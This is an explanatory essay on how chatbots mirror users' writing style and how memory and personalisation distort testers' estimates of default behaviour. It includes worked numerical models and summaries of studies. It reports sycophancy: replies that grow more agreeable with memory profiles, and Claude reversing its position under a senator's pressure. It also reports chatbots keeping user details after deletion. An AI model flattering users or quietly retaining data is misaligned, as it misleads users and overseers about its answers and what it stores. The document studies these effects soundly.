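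Zhang and Yu suggest that customers expect a chatbot to be less sensitive to manners and nuance. If so, customers are adapting to their idea of the chatbot, much as the lower-status speakers in the 1982 accent study adapted to a stereotype. The change also makes their writing less like the polite, grammatical prose that chatbots usually produce. The comparison used existing customer chats, so the people who reached a human agent may have differed in other ways from those who got the chatbot. Zhang and Yu could not release the data for others to check.

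An experiment can show more directly whether a chatbot's style changes the user's, because the researchers control how the chatbot writes. In *Mind the Style*, 312 people used a chatbot called NAVI, built on GPT-4.1, to find an embassy on a map. The researchers randomly gave each person either a warm, encouraging version or a brief, businesslike one, and both described the same route. The warm version wrote longer messages, but its users did not write longer messages or use more positive words. A model trained to compare writing styles also did not rate people's writing as closer to that of the version they had used.

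In the same experiment, NAVI's use of 15 out of 37 types of word, including numbers and personal pronouns, correlated with its user's. These correlations don't show that users copied NAVI, because NAVI could have been following the user, and both were discussing the same streets. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids that problem, and it showed no general shift in style. But participants had at most eight minutes and a simple task, so the result may not apply to a long personal conversation.

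People quickly pick up individual words from a chatbot. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, had 496 people play a game in which they had to find the picture a chatbot was describing. The researchers secretly told the chatbot which of two synonyms to use, such as "mug" or "cup". When players later described the pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 61 per cent of the time and the alternative 17 per cent of the time.

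The players then spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles and described new pictures with no chatbot present. They still used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time, against 23 per cent for the alternative. The researchers had randomly chosen which word each player would see, so the chatbot must have caused the difference.

The two experiments are compatible because a name for an object is easier to adopt than warmth or brevity. Using the same name also helps players in a guessing game, whereas warmth or brevity would not have helped participants find an embassy. A tester who has just read several replies could therefore repeat the chatbot's vocabulary in a new chat without having taken on its tone. The synonym experiment ended within minutes, so it doesn't show whether people would still use the words the next day.

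### Changes over months and years

Most evidence about longer periods concerns whole populations. Yakura and colleagues also studied 824,634 podcast episodes, screened to keep only unscripted conversation. They looked for words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous". To estimate how often speakers would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they combined the frequencies of other words whose use had followed the same course as "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44 per cent higher than estimated.

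Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, and by the end of the data it was 15 per cent below the estimate. The fall began around the time OpenAI made GPT-4o free and the public came to see "delve" as a sign of AI writing, but "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common than before.

Speech is easier to interpret than written text as evidence, because nobody can paste a chatbot's words into a live conversation. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) summarises an analysis of more than 880,000 news articles, academic papers, social media posts and other texts, whose style became sharply less varied when ChatGPT arrived. Chatbots may have written parts of some of those texts, so the drop doesn't show that people write differently when they write without one.

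Even the podcasts can't show whether a particular speaker changed after using ChatGPT, since someone may have picked up "delve" from a colleague or an article. In Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026), Morteza Dehghani, who oversaw the study of written texts, says that people who do not use chatbots are also starting to write more like them.

*How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 prompts to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025 and found that the later prompts were less polite and more fragmentary. The largest change, 14.9 percentage points, was a move away from spelling out what the chatbot should do. These changes made the prompts less like the chatbot's own full sentences.

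The way a population of users writes can change even if no individual user changes. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Individual users' sentences became 6 to 10 per cent more complex, measured by length. The change across the whole population was about three times as large, mainly because newer users wrote differently from earlier ones. People who went on to use Copilot heavily had already written differently near the start.

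Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, found similarly stable habits among 7,955 WildChat users. They separated what each person asked for from the wording around it, such as "can you please" or "I want you to". Users settled on a limited set of phrasings within a few sessions. Phrasings from their earliest sessions came back 5 to 50 times more often than others. When people switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began experimenting again.

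Users carry these habits into new chats. An experienced tester may therefore open every session with much the same phrasing, and switching to a newer model may change that phrasing just when the tester wants to compare the two models. But neither study measured whether users' phrasing came to resemble the chatbot's. Chen and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether the pronoun shifts they found last beyond a conversation.

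Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat contains unusually many expert users and many automated requests that are not really conversations. Chen and colleagues, Blevins, Mitiaeva and Xiao, and Zhu and colleagues all relied on WildChat, so their agreement may partly reflect the same unusual group of people.

### Do people notice when a chatbot adapts to them?

One experiment suggests that people are poor judges of this. In *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025), 162 American adults chatted for ten minutes with a companion chatbot built on GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. One version had a fixed instruction to be helpful, friendly and moderately formal. The other also received a new style instruction before each reply, such as to be casual and friendly, which software wrote after analysing the function words in the person's last five messages. Participants did not know which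 version they had.

Afterwards, participants rated how much the chatbot's style had seemed to adapt to theirs. The fixed version, which had no instruction to adapt, averaged 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.74 for the adaptive version. Participants also found the fixed version more personal and more satisfying.

The transcripts do not support the ratings. On average, the two versions matched their users' function words about equally well, though the match declined during chats with the fixed version and stayed steadier with the adaptive one. Brandt and Wang suspect that the adaptive version's changes of tone made it seem inconsistent, but they did not test this.

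A tester's sense of whether a chatbot adapted is therefore weak evidence, and counting words in the transcript is a better check. The experiment doesn't show that mirroring always goes unnoticed, because both versions matched their users to some degree. Testing whether people can detect mirroring would require including a chatbot that doesn't mirror.

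## How does mirroring turn into a wrong estimate?

When a chatbot mirrors a tester's style, a tester who treats its replies as its default behaviour gets an estimate somewhere between that default and their own habit. A small model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how large the error can be and why opening a new chat does not remove it.

### A model of the conversation

Suppose a tester wants to know how many exclamation marks a chatbot puts in a reply. Let *d* be the chatbot's default count, *u* the count in the user's message and *m* the count in the reply:

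*m* = (1 − *a*)*d* + *au*

The coefficient *a* is the strength of the chatbot's mirroring. At 0 the chatbot keeps to its default whatever the user writes, and at 1 it matches the user's count exactly. The user has a habit, *h*, and may move from it towards the reply they have just read:

next *u* = (1 − *b*)*h* + *bm*

Suppose a chatbot has *d* = 2, a lively user has *h* = 10, *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.1. The low value of *b* fits the finding in *Mind the Style* that users changed their style little, if at all.

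The user's first message comes before any reply, so it contains 10 exclamation marks. The first reply contains 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10, or 5.2. The user's second message contains 9.52, and the second reply contains 5.008. By the third reply, the count has nearly settled at 5.0.

To find the settled value directly, put the user's equation into the chatbot's:

*m* = (1 − *a*)*d* + *a*(1 − *b*)*h* + *abm*

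Moving *abm* to the left and dividing by 1 − *ab* gives

*m* = [(1 − *a*)*d* + *a*(1 − *b*)*h*] / (1 − *ab*)

With these numbers, that is 4.8 / 0.96, or 5.0. Starting a fresh session to avoid distortion from the long conversation would give a slightly worse estimate, because the first reply there is 5.2, further from the true default of 2. The user had moved a little towards the chatbot during the long conversation, but goes back to their full habit after restarting. If *b* were 0.5, the long conversation would settle at 4.0, while the first reply would still be 5.2.

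The same equations describe two people in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a standard account of how opinions change in a group. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey of the field, explains that each member has a private opinion that never changes and an expressed opinion that also responds to other people's. The chatbot's default and the user's habit correspond to the private opinions, and their messages correspond to the expressed ones. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) states that if all the members of such a group influence each other, directly or indirectly, and each holds on to their starting opinion to some extent, the discussion settles on weighted averages of the starting opinions. In the exclamation-mark example, the reply settles at 62.5 per cent default and 37.5 per cent habit, and more turns will not bring it closer to the default.

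Starting a new conversation can also seem to confirm an impression from an earlier one. In *When Claudia met Claudius*, the biologist Richard Dawkins (2026) describes talking with Claude for about three days and then starting a new conversation with a second instance. Both gave him an overwhelming feeling that they were human. Claude may give many people that impression, but the second conversation is weak evidence that it does, because the same person was writing both times.

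### Using two openings

Removing the exclamation marks from the opening causes the opposite error. With *u* = 0, the first reply contains 1.2 exclamation marks, which is too few, because the chatbot also mirrors their absence. An opening with two would give the right estimate, but the tester would need to know the default already to choose that number.

If the model is correct, two different openings are enough to calculate the chatbot's default, *d*. An opening with 0 exclamation marks gets a reply with 1.2, and an opening with 10 gets a reply with 5.2. The reply rises by 4 when the opening rises by 10, so the strength of mirroring, *a*, is 0.4. Dividing 1.2 by 1 − *a* then gives *d* = 2.

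The two replies average 3.2. If default behaviour means the average reply to a stated set of openings, 3.2 is the correct figure for these two openings, weighted equally. The model's *d* is instead the level at which the chatbot neither raises nor lowers the user's count. Testers need to report which of the two they mean.

With real prompts, researchers can fit a line through many pairs of messages and replies. *It's How You Ask* (2026), a study of how gender-associated language affects chatbots, does this for GPT-4. It predicts the length, formality and politeness of replies from the same features of the prompts. It measures each feature in standard deviations, so its slopes would need converting before they could be used as *a*. Correlations such as those Doan and colleagues reported can't be used as *a* either. A chatbot that added exactly one exclamation mark for every ten of the user's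 would have a correlation of 1 but an *a* of only 0.1.

### Comparing versions and chatbots

A tester might hope that the error cancels out in a comparison, since the same person writes to both models. It cancels only partly. For two first replies, the apparent difference is

(1 − *a*)(*d*₁ − *d*₂) + *a*(*u*₁ − *u*₂)

If the tester writes the same way both times, the second term disappears, but the first still shrinks the true difference, multiplying it by 1 − *a*. In the table, *a* is always 0.4 and the two defaults are 8 and 2, so the true difference is 6.

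| Who is writing | Reply when *d* = 8 | Reply when *d* = 2 | Apparent difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tester at 6, before and after an update | 7.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| One tester at 6, to two rival chatbots | 7.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Users at 12 to the first chatbot and at 0 to the second | 9.6 | 1.2 | 8.4 |
| Users at 0 to the first chatbot and at 12 to the second | 4.8 | 6.0 | −1.2 |

In the first case, a company has cut its chatbot's exclamation marks from 8 to 2, but a careful tester reports a drop only a little over half that size. The same effect shrinks the measured difference between two rival products, making them look more alike than they are.

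Comparing chatbots that have different groups of users can exaggerate or reverse the difference between their defaults. If lively writers choose the livelier chatbot and reserved writers choose the other, the measured difference grows from 6 to 8.4. If they choose the other way round, the chatbot with the lower default appears livelier.

A tester's own history can cause a similar problem. Suppose someone has used the livelier chatbot for so long that they now write with 8 exclamation marks themselves. When they try the reserved one, its first reply contains 4.4, more than twice its default.

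An update can also change *a* without changing *d*. If *a* falls from 0.4 to 0.1 while *d* stays at 2, a tester writing at 6 sees the count drop from 3.6 to 2.4. They will probably report a calmer default, although the chatbot is only mirroring its users less.

Different chatbots attract different users. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude that people had shared through public links. User messages averaged 33 tokens on Perplexity and 185 on Gemini. Requests for information made up 63 per cent of messages on Perplexity, a search product, and 34 per cent on ChatGPT.

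In the same collection, a chatbot's tone is hard to separate from its users'. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.3 per cent of Grok's replies as toxic and 1.8 per cent of Perplexity's, the highest and lowest rates of the five platforms. But Grok's users also had the highest rate, at 4.0 per cent, and Perplexity's the lowest, at 1.3 per cent. Within every platform, conversations with more toxic users also had more toxic replies (correlations of 0.45 to 0.63). Some of the gap between Grok and Perplexity could therefore come from the people using them. It isn't possible to tell how much from the correlations, because shared topics and users' reactions to the chatbot may also contribute to them.

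### What the model leaves out

Real mirroring may not follow a straight line. The emoji rule in Claude's 2025 system prompts works more like a switch. If a chatbot uses three emoji whenever the user includes any, and none otherwise, openings with 0 and 10 emoji get replies with 0 and 3. The two-opening method then gives *a* = 0.3 and *d* = 0, which predicts 0.3 emoji in reply to a message with one, but the chatbot would use three. Any two points fit a line, so a tester needs at least a third opening to detect the bend. In the exclamation mark example, an opening with 5 should get a reply with 3.2 if the line is straight.

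Some replies may even move away from the user's tone. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (Bardol, 2025) put 52 questions to GPT-4 in positive, neutral and negative wordings. Answers were positive 50 per cent of the time for the positive wording, 15 per cent for the neutral and 35 per cent for the negative. If answers had become steadily more positive as the wording did, the negative wording would have drawn the fewest positive answers.

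Bardol interprets this as the model cheering up a negative user, but the method allows a more mundane explanation. GPT-4 rated its own answers, and "positive" meant that an answer took an affirmative position on the question. If a user doubts that coffee improves concentration and the model replies that it does, the answer counts as positive even if its tone is flat. Bardol also collected only one answer per wording, and the text and the table give different counts of how many of the 52 negative prompts drew negative answers (14 or 6). The result justifies checking for bends but is too weak to establish one.

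The chatbot may hardly mirror other features. Dawkins asked one new Claude whether Donald Trump was the worst president in American history and another whether he was the best. Both gave similar answers, listing opinions on each side without choosing one. For a feature like that, *a* is close to 0 and the tester's opening barely distorts the estimate, though two replies are not enough to be sure.

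Dawkins then described this test in his two long conversations with Claude, which called the even-handed answers cowardly and the "best ever" claim indefensible. Claude's letters also repeated expressions from his earlier chats, such as "the debugging suit", his private phrase for careful fact-checking. In the model, a feature with *a* = 0 does not change however long the conversation lasts. But a real chatbot has the whole conversation in its context, so an answer that stays the same after one loaded question may still change after hours of discussion.

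*Gemma Needs Help* (2026) reports that language models' replies became more distressed as users kept rejecting their answers. When neutral messages such as "Continue" replaced the rejections, frustration stayed flat. The mirroring model can't reproduce this steady climb in distress, because its replies depend only on the latest message and settle within a few turns.

Random variation between replies adds another error. Suppose the number of exclamation marks per reply has a standard deviation of 2. With one reply to each of the two openings, the estimate of *a* has a standard error of about 0.28, so a true value of 0.4 could easily come out as 0.1 or 0.7. With 25 replies to each, the standard errors are about 0.06 for *a* and half an exclamation mark for *d*.

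### Why shared transcripts mislead

Many people form their view of a chatbot from conversations that others have posted, and people tend to post the striking ones. This selection increases the effect of mirroring on their estimate. Suppose 1,000 people use the chatbot with *d* = 2 and *a* = 0.4. 950 ordinary users write with 2 exclamation marks and get 2 back, while 50 excited users write with 20 and get 9.2. The average reply contains about 2.4. If half of the excited users and 2 per cent of the others post their chats, readers see 25 excited chats and 19 ordinary ones, in which the average reply contains 6.1 exclamation marks.

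In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 30,000 screenshots of chats with companion chatbots that users posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. They note that chats that break rules or go wrong often become entertainment in such forums, which encourages people to push the chatbot further. The typical screenshot showed only five turns, so readers often see a startling reply without the earlier messages that led to it.

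*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appropriately treats the ShareChat collection as evidence of what users made public, not of ordinary private use.

Psychiatry has the same problem with reports of delusions linked to chatbots. Augustin and colleagues point out that only severe cases reach doctors or journalists, and that nobody knows how many heavy users come to no harm. They also summarise two analyses that show how much the choice of conversations matters. In chats from 19 users with delusional conversations, more than 45 per cent of all messages contained delusional content. In 1.5 million Claude conversations, fewer than one in a thousand showed severe distortion of reality. The analyses used different measures, so their figures can't be compared directly, but a reader who saw only the first set of chats would have a very poor idea of a typical one.

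Sometimes the human influence is invisible. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, became famous for posts in which agents founded a religion and declared hostility to humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. The agents' software woke them at regular intervals of four hours or more, so irregular posting suggested that a person was prompting them. Li traced none of six viral phenomena to a clearly autonomous agent, and traced four to accounts with signs of human involvement. Irregular timing is only indirect evidence, but Li also cites an investigation which found that several viral screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site.

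### Leading questions that the asker doesn't notice

Testers can easily count the exclamation marks in their own prompts, but it is much harder for them to see how far a question suggests its answer. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, an essay on people who believe they have brought a chatbot to life, quotes a Reddit user who had been treating the chatbot's consciousness as a hypothetical premise. The user asked leading questions and got leading answers, but recognised this only in hindsight, after a psychotic episode that lasted about a week and a half. The essay offers, as a good guess about the cause, that models pick up small clues about what a user would like to hear and then play along.

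Correcting for mirroring can make the estimate worse if the tester misses a cue in their own opening. Suppose leading questions are scored on the same scale as exclamation marks, and the tester's opening scores 5 when they believe it scores 0. The chatbot's true default is 2, and its reply scores 3.2. If the tester knows that *a* is 0.4 and corrects for an opening of 0, they divide 3.2 by 0.6 and get 5.3, which is further from the true default than the uncorrected 3.2.

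A question can suggest its own answer. In March 2026, the US senator Bernie Sanders published a video interview with Claude about privacy, which has had more than two million views. According to Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets* (2026), he began by asking how much of the information that AI collects is used, and what about its collection "would surprise the American people". The question assumes that something would, and Claude replied with what would "probably shock most Americans". It is not known whether Sanders noticed the assumption.

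Sanders later asked about a moratorium on new data centres. Claude first set out the trade-offs and leaned towards targeted rules. When Sanders objected that AI companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to block such rules, Claude called its own answer naive and supported the moratorium. Techdirt attributes the reversal to sycophancy. That is plausible, but Sanders had also given a reason, which might change a good adviser's mind. To distinguish sycophancy from persuasion, a tester could repeat the conversation with an equally strong argument against a moratorium, and again with an objection that contains no argument.

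Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, also interviewed Claude about the video, after telling it that he wanted to show how silly such interviews were. Claude then criticised the senator's questions and defended Anthropic's business model. Masnick disclosed what he had told Claude beforehand, but viewers of the Sanders video cannot know what, if anything, the senator's team typed before the first question on screen.

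## What does a chatbot carry over from earlier conversations, and does a fresh account remove it?

A new chat contains no earlier turns, but the app may still give the model notes about the user, material from past conversations and settings the user chose months ago. A fresh account removes almost all of this. It doesn't change how the tester writes, so the chatbot can still mirror the tester's style.

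### What can follow a user into a new chat

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the sources ChatGPT can use, depending on the user's plan and region: past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT looks through past chats only when they seem likely to improve a reply. It may also use the name on the account.

In 2026, OpenAI began replacing the list of separate memories with a summary that a background process keeps up to date. OpenAI's *Dreaming* presents memory as a way for conversations to start "from shared context rather than from scratch". That saves ordinary users from repeating themselves, but a tester measuring default behaviour needs conversations that start from scratch.

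Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists communication preferences and working style among the things Claude remembers. If Claude has noted that a user likes short, informal answers, such an answer in a new chat may reflect the note more than Claude's default. Claude saves these notes during a conversation, so they can affect the next one. Memory is turned on from the start for individual accounts, and now also for each member of most organisations created since 31 October 2026. On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats.

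ChatGPT users can choose a personality, such as Friendly, Efficient or Quirky. The choice applies to every chat, including old ones, though OpenAI says a saved memory that asks for something different can override it. A tester who chose Quirky and forgot about it would still get jokes and odd metaphors months later. One of OpenAI's sample replies in the standard setting contains a rocket emoji, although OpenAI describes that setting as clear and neutral.

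Gemini can use information from outside its own chats through Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets users choose which sources to connect from Gmail, Google Drive, Google Photos, YouTube and their search history. Google describes a gradual release to adult subscribers in the United States who use Gemini in English. Personalisation from past Gemini chats, by contrast, was on by default at launch, according to Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*.

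Information can also move between companies. Anthropic offers an experimental tool for importing memories from other chatbots, so someone who switches from ChatGPT to Claude can bring part of an old account into a new one.

Readers of a posted conversation usually can't see what the chatbot carried over from earlier ones. ChatGPT may show a list below a reply of the personal sources it used, but OpenAI says that the list may be incomplete and that shared links leave it out. A startling reply in a shared ChatGPT conversation may therefore depend on months of earlier chats unknown to the reader.

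### What each setting clears

Starting a new chat clears only the conversation. All three products have a temporary chat and ways to turn memory off, but these settings do different things. The table draws on the companies' help pages and, for Gemini's temporary chats, on a report by Android Authority. The last row is an inference from how the features work, because the companies do not present a fresh account as a testing tool.

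| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chat | Keeps memories, instructions and personality | Keeps memories and preferences | Keeps personalisation, and turns Personal Intelligence back on |
| Temporary chat | Drops memories, custom instructions and plugins only if the user selects "Unpersonalized" | Drops memories but keeps custom styles and personal preferences | Drops personalised replies and connected apps |
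| Memory off | Stops using memories but keeps past chats | "Pause" keeps memories unused, while "reset" deletes them | A switch for each chat drops past chats, instructions and connected apps |
| Fresh account | Has no past chats, memories or instructions, but has an account name | Has no past chats or memories unless the user imports some | Has no past chats, and no linked data if the Google Account is also new |

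The name "temporary chat" can mislead testers, because in ChatGPT it mainly means that the conversation stays out of the user's history. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, users who want a chat without personalization must select "Unpersonalized" before the first message and can't change the setting afterwards. OpenAI does not list the chosen personality among the things this option turns off, so a careful tester would also set the personality to Default.

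Claude's incognito chats ignore memories, but they can still use custom styles and personal preferences, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*. If a tester once set a preference against bullet points, plain prose in an incognito chat could look like Claude's default.

In Gemini, a user can turn Personal Intelligence off partway through a chat, but the earlier turns, including any personalised replies, stay in the model's context. The user can also regenerate a personalised reply without personalisation, which lets testers quickly compare two replies to the same message.

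Testers can also contaminate later tests by saving a temporary ChatGPT conversation, which turns it into a regular chat that may influence future replies. Copying the text into a separate file avoids this. Turning memory off during a test doesn't fully solve the problem in ChatGPT, because it may form memories from those chats if the user turns memory on again later. Claude does not add conversations to memory if they took place while memory was paused.

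OpenAI says that ChatGPT may use limited information from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations. No personalisation setting turns this off. Someone who repeatedly tests how ChatGPT responds to a person in crisis could therefore affect their own later results, even in unpersonalised chats.

Even on a fresh account, the first test conversation can leave notes that affect the second if memory is on. Testers who want to run the same opening ten times must turn memory off before they start or use ten accounts.

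### Why cleaning an old account is difficult

People may not know what an old account contains, because most memories form without a request. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 7,051 memory updates from 766 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They checked whether the user's message just before each update contained a command such as "remember this", in any of four languages and allowing for typing errors. They found one before only 4.64 per cent of the updates.

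An earlier analysis, *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026), found almost the same proportion in a different group. Of 2,050 memories collected from users mainly in Europe and the United States, ChatGPT had created 96 per cent without being asked. About half of the memories contained psychological information, such as a person's wishes, intentions or fears.

Both studies looked for requests by searching for particular words, so they may have missed some. A user who writes "I'm vegetarian, so keep that in mind" is asking ChatGPT to remember something, but may not use any of the listed phrases. The true share of unrequested memories could therefore be somewhat lower than 95 per cent, though only a great many missed requests would change the overall finding.

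The results also describe ChatGPT's older system of separate memories. Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026 OpenAI had made the memory summary the default, and that the data users can download no longer seemed to include individual memories, so researchers can't easily repeat the count for the new system. Users can also inspect less than before, since OpenAI says the summary leaves out some of what ChatGPT can draw on.

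Deleting old information takes several steps. To remove one fact from ChatGPT, a user may have to delete it from saved memories and the memory summary, delete the original chat and any file that contains it, then disconnect any app that also holds it. Deleting a Claude conversation doesn't delete the memories that came from it. Google tells Gemini users to delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app, because Gemini could still get the information from either one.

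Even then, some information may remain. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion chatbot Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two people with unusual personal details, fed those details to each chatbot over many conversations, and then questioned it in new ones. A chatbot that produced one of these details had probably kept it from an earlier conversation.

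The memory users could see contained, on average, about 20 per cent fewer details than the chatbots had stored. After the researchers deleted everything they could, all five chatbots still revealed some details, though far fewer than before. Delay may partly explain this, since OpenAI says deletions can take time to take effect. The audit used only two invented people, so it can't give a precise rate for ordinary users, but its results are a good reason to open a new account instead of trying to empty an old one.

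### The same questions in 800 people's accounts

Researchers can test how much stored information matters by sending identical messages from many accounts. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, split evenly among Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted in 13 fixed prompts and copied the replies into a survey. Because everyone used the same prompts, differences between the chatbots' replies to different participants could not come from prompt style.

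The researchers also sent the prompts through the API to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. These requests were stateless, meaning the model received no earlier conversation and no information about a user.

Nine of the prompts asked for five recommendations each, on subjects such as films, restaurants and haircuts. Wang and colleagues compared 100 replies from each source and measured variety in three ways, including a count of the different options. Replies from people's accounts were more varied on all nine prompts and by all three measures. When the prompt asked for companies, Tesla appeared in 93 per cent of the API replies and the clothing company Patagonia in 91 per cent, compared with 35 and 37 per cent of the replies from people's accounts.

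The other four prompts came from standard tests. Two were medical questions from MMLU, which measures knowledge, and two were moral questions from ETHICS. On one of the medical questions, people's accounts produced all four possible answers, including some that never appeared through the API. Answers to factual questions can therefore vary more in people's accounts than through the API. But the researchers chose questions on which the models already gave varying answers, so this result doesn't establish how often that happens with ordinary questions.

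Wang and colleagues then tried to imitate personal accounts through the API in three ways. They placed one of the following before each prompt:

- a randomly chosen conversation from WildChat
- the WildChat material most relevant to the prompt
- a short profile of an invented user

Replies after the WildChat material were less varied than those from real accounts, while replies after a profile tended to be more varied. This wider spread is not necessarily realistic, because the invented users might receive recommendations that few real users would see.

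Stored information could affect test scores too. The researchers asked each model 514 MMLU questions with ten simulated users, and the scores varied more than in ordinary API runs. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower with added histories or profiles than in any of its ordinary runs. The variation was comparable to the 3.7-point gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models on a public leaderboard that used the same questions.

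When histories were added, GPT-4o mini answered 23 per cent of the questions in at least one way that it had not in ten ordinary runs. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figure was 25 per cent. Some of those answers might have appeared by chance in another ten ordinary runs, so the histories may not account for all of them.

### How much of the Tesla gap is personalisation?

The gap between 93 and 35 per cent is easy to misread as the effect of personalisation. The 93 per cent came from the API and the 35 per cent from the apps, which can differ in their system prompts, settings and tools. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need a third figure, *c*, for the percentage of Tesla recommendations in the app on an account with no stored information. The gap then splits into two parts:

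93 − 35 = (93 − *c*) + (*c* − 35)

The first bracket is the difference between the API and the app, and the second is the effect of what the accounts had stored. Personalisation would explain 55 of the 58 points if *c* were 90, but only 5 if it were 40. The study had no group using fresh accounts, so it can't show which is closer to the truth.

The simulated users avoid this problem because all their replies came through the API. Their results show that adding information about a user is enough to change a model's answers. But the researchers did not know what information the apps had given the models, so they could not tell how much of the variety in real accounts came from it.

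Both models are old, and ChatGPT's memory has changed since the study. The Tesla figures are good evidence that an API test can poorly reflect what users see, but they don't measure how much memory affects a chatbot in late 2026. The study examined the content of recommendations and test answers, but not how much tone or formatting varied between accounts.

### Does memory make a chatbot more agreeable?

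Memory could also make a chatbot more likely to take the user's side. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 38 American students to use a chatbot for their everyday questions for about two weeks. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1 Mini and kept each student's messages, 90 on average, in one continuous conversation.

Jain and colleagues then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as "agreement sycophancy" if it did not even hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies, and its labels matched the majority of three human judges in 81.5 per cent of a sample.

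Each model answered first without context and then with each of three kinds of added text: a student's real conversation, a memory profile distilled from that conversation, and unrelated synthetic conversations of similar length. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic replies without context and the estimated change, in percentage points, with each kind of added text.

| Model | No context | Student's conversation | Memory profile |
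|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

A memory profile raised Gemini's rate from about 30 to about 75 per cent. The profile contained less information than the full conversation it came from, but had a much larger effect on three of the five models. One likely reason is that the prompt containing the profile also told the model to personalise its reply. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the facts about the user.

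The unrelated conversations also made some models more agreeable, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These conversations contained nothing about the student, so personalisation can't explain the increase. The Llama results are less reliable than the others because the model produced nonsense after many of the long texts. The researchers excluded 55 per cent of the synthetic contexts and 38 per cent of the students' conversations for that model.

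The experiment is only a rough guide to memory in commercial chatbots. Jain and colleagues wrote their own memory profiles rather than using those Google or Anthropic would have produced. The students' conversations also contained replies from GPT-4.1 Mini, which was the most agreeable of the five models when tested without context. The other models received those replies and may have continued in the same manner.

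Jain and colleagues also tested whether models mirrored the students' political views. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explained possible policies on ten subjects, such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's conversation. The students rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation matched their own politics. Adding the conversation made no significant difference overall. The explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model could infer them, and then by roughly a quarter to half a point.

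A long history doesn't always produce mirroring. Someone who has spent two weeks asking about statistics homework may have revealed little about their politics, so the model has no political view to mirror. It can still mirror their writing style, which appears in every message.

### Which part of the stored information matters?

A larger experiment varied the profile and the conversation separately. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and Grok-4. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular invented person, and recorded whether the model endorsed a claim it should have corrected or questioned, which they call inappropriate agreement.

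The models answered each message under 13 conditions. The table shows how some of these conditions changed the average rate of inappropriate agreement, compared with the message alone. The long texts contained about 32,000 tokens.

| Text before the message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Profile of the person asking | +6.97 |
| Profile of someone else | Little change |
| Long conversation by an invented person, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
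| Long text about maths, science and coding | −1.45 |
| Matching profile, then the long science text | +2.42 |
| Matching profile, then a long conversation by the same person | +3.53 |

A one-paragraph profile placed directly before the message increased agreeableness the most. All 14 models became more agreeable, with increases from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile had little effect, so the increase depended on the profile matching the person who seemed to be asking.

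The profile mattered less when a long text separated it from the message. After the science text, its effect was 3.87 points (2.42 − (−1.45)), a little over half its effect without the text. A memory may therefore distort replies most at the start of a chat, where testers usually look.

The science text slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, but in Jain and colleagues' experiment, unrelated conversations increased it for two of the models. These results may not conflict, because the texts, models and questions all differed. Together, they suggest that context length alone does not consistently make a model more agreeable.

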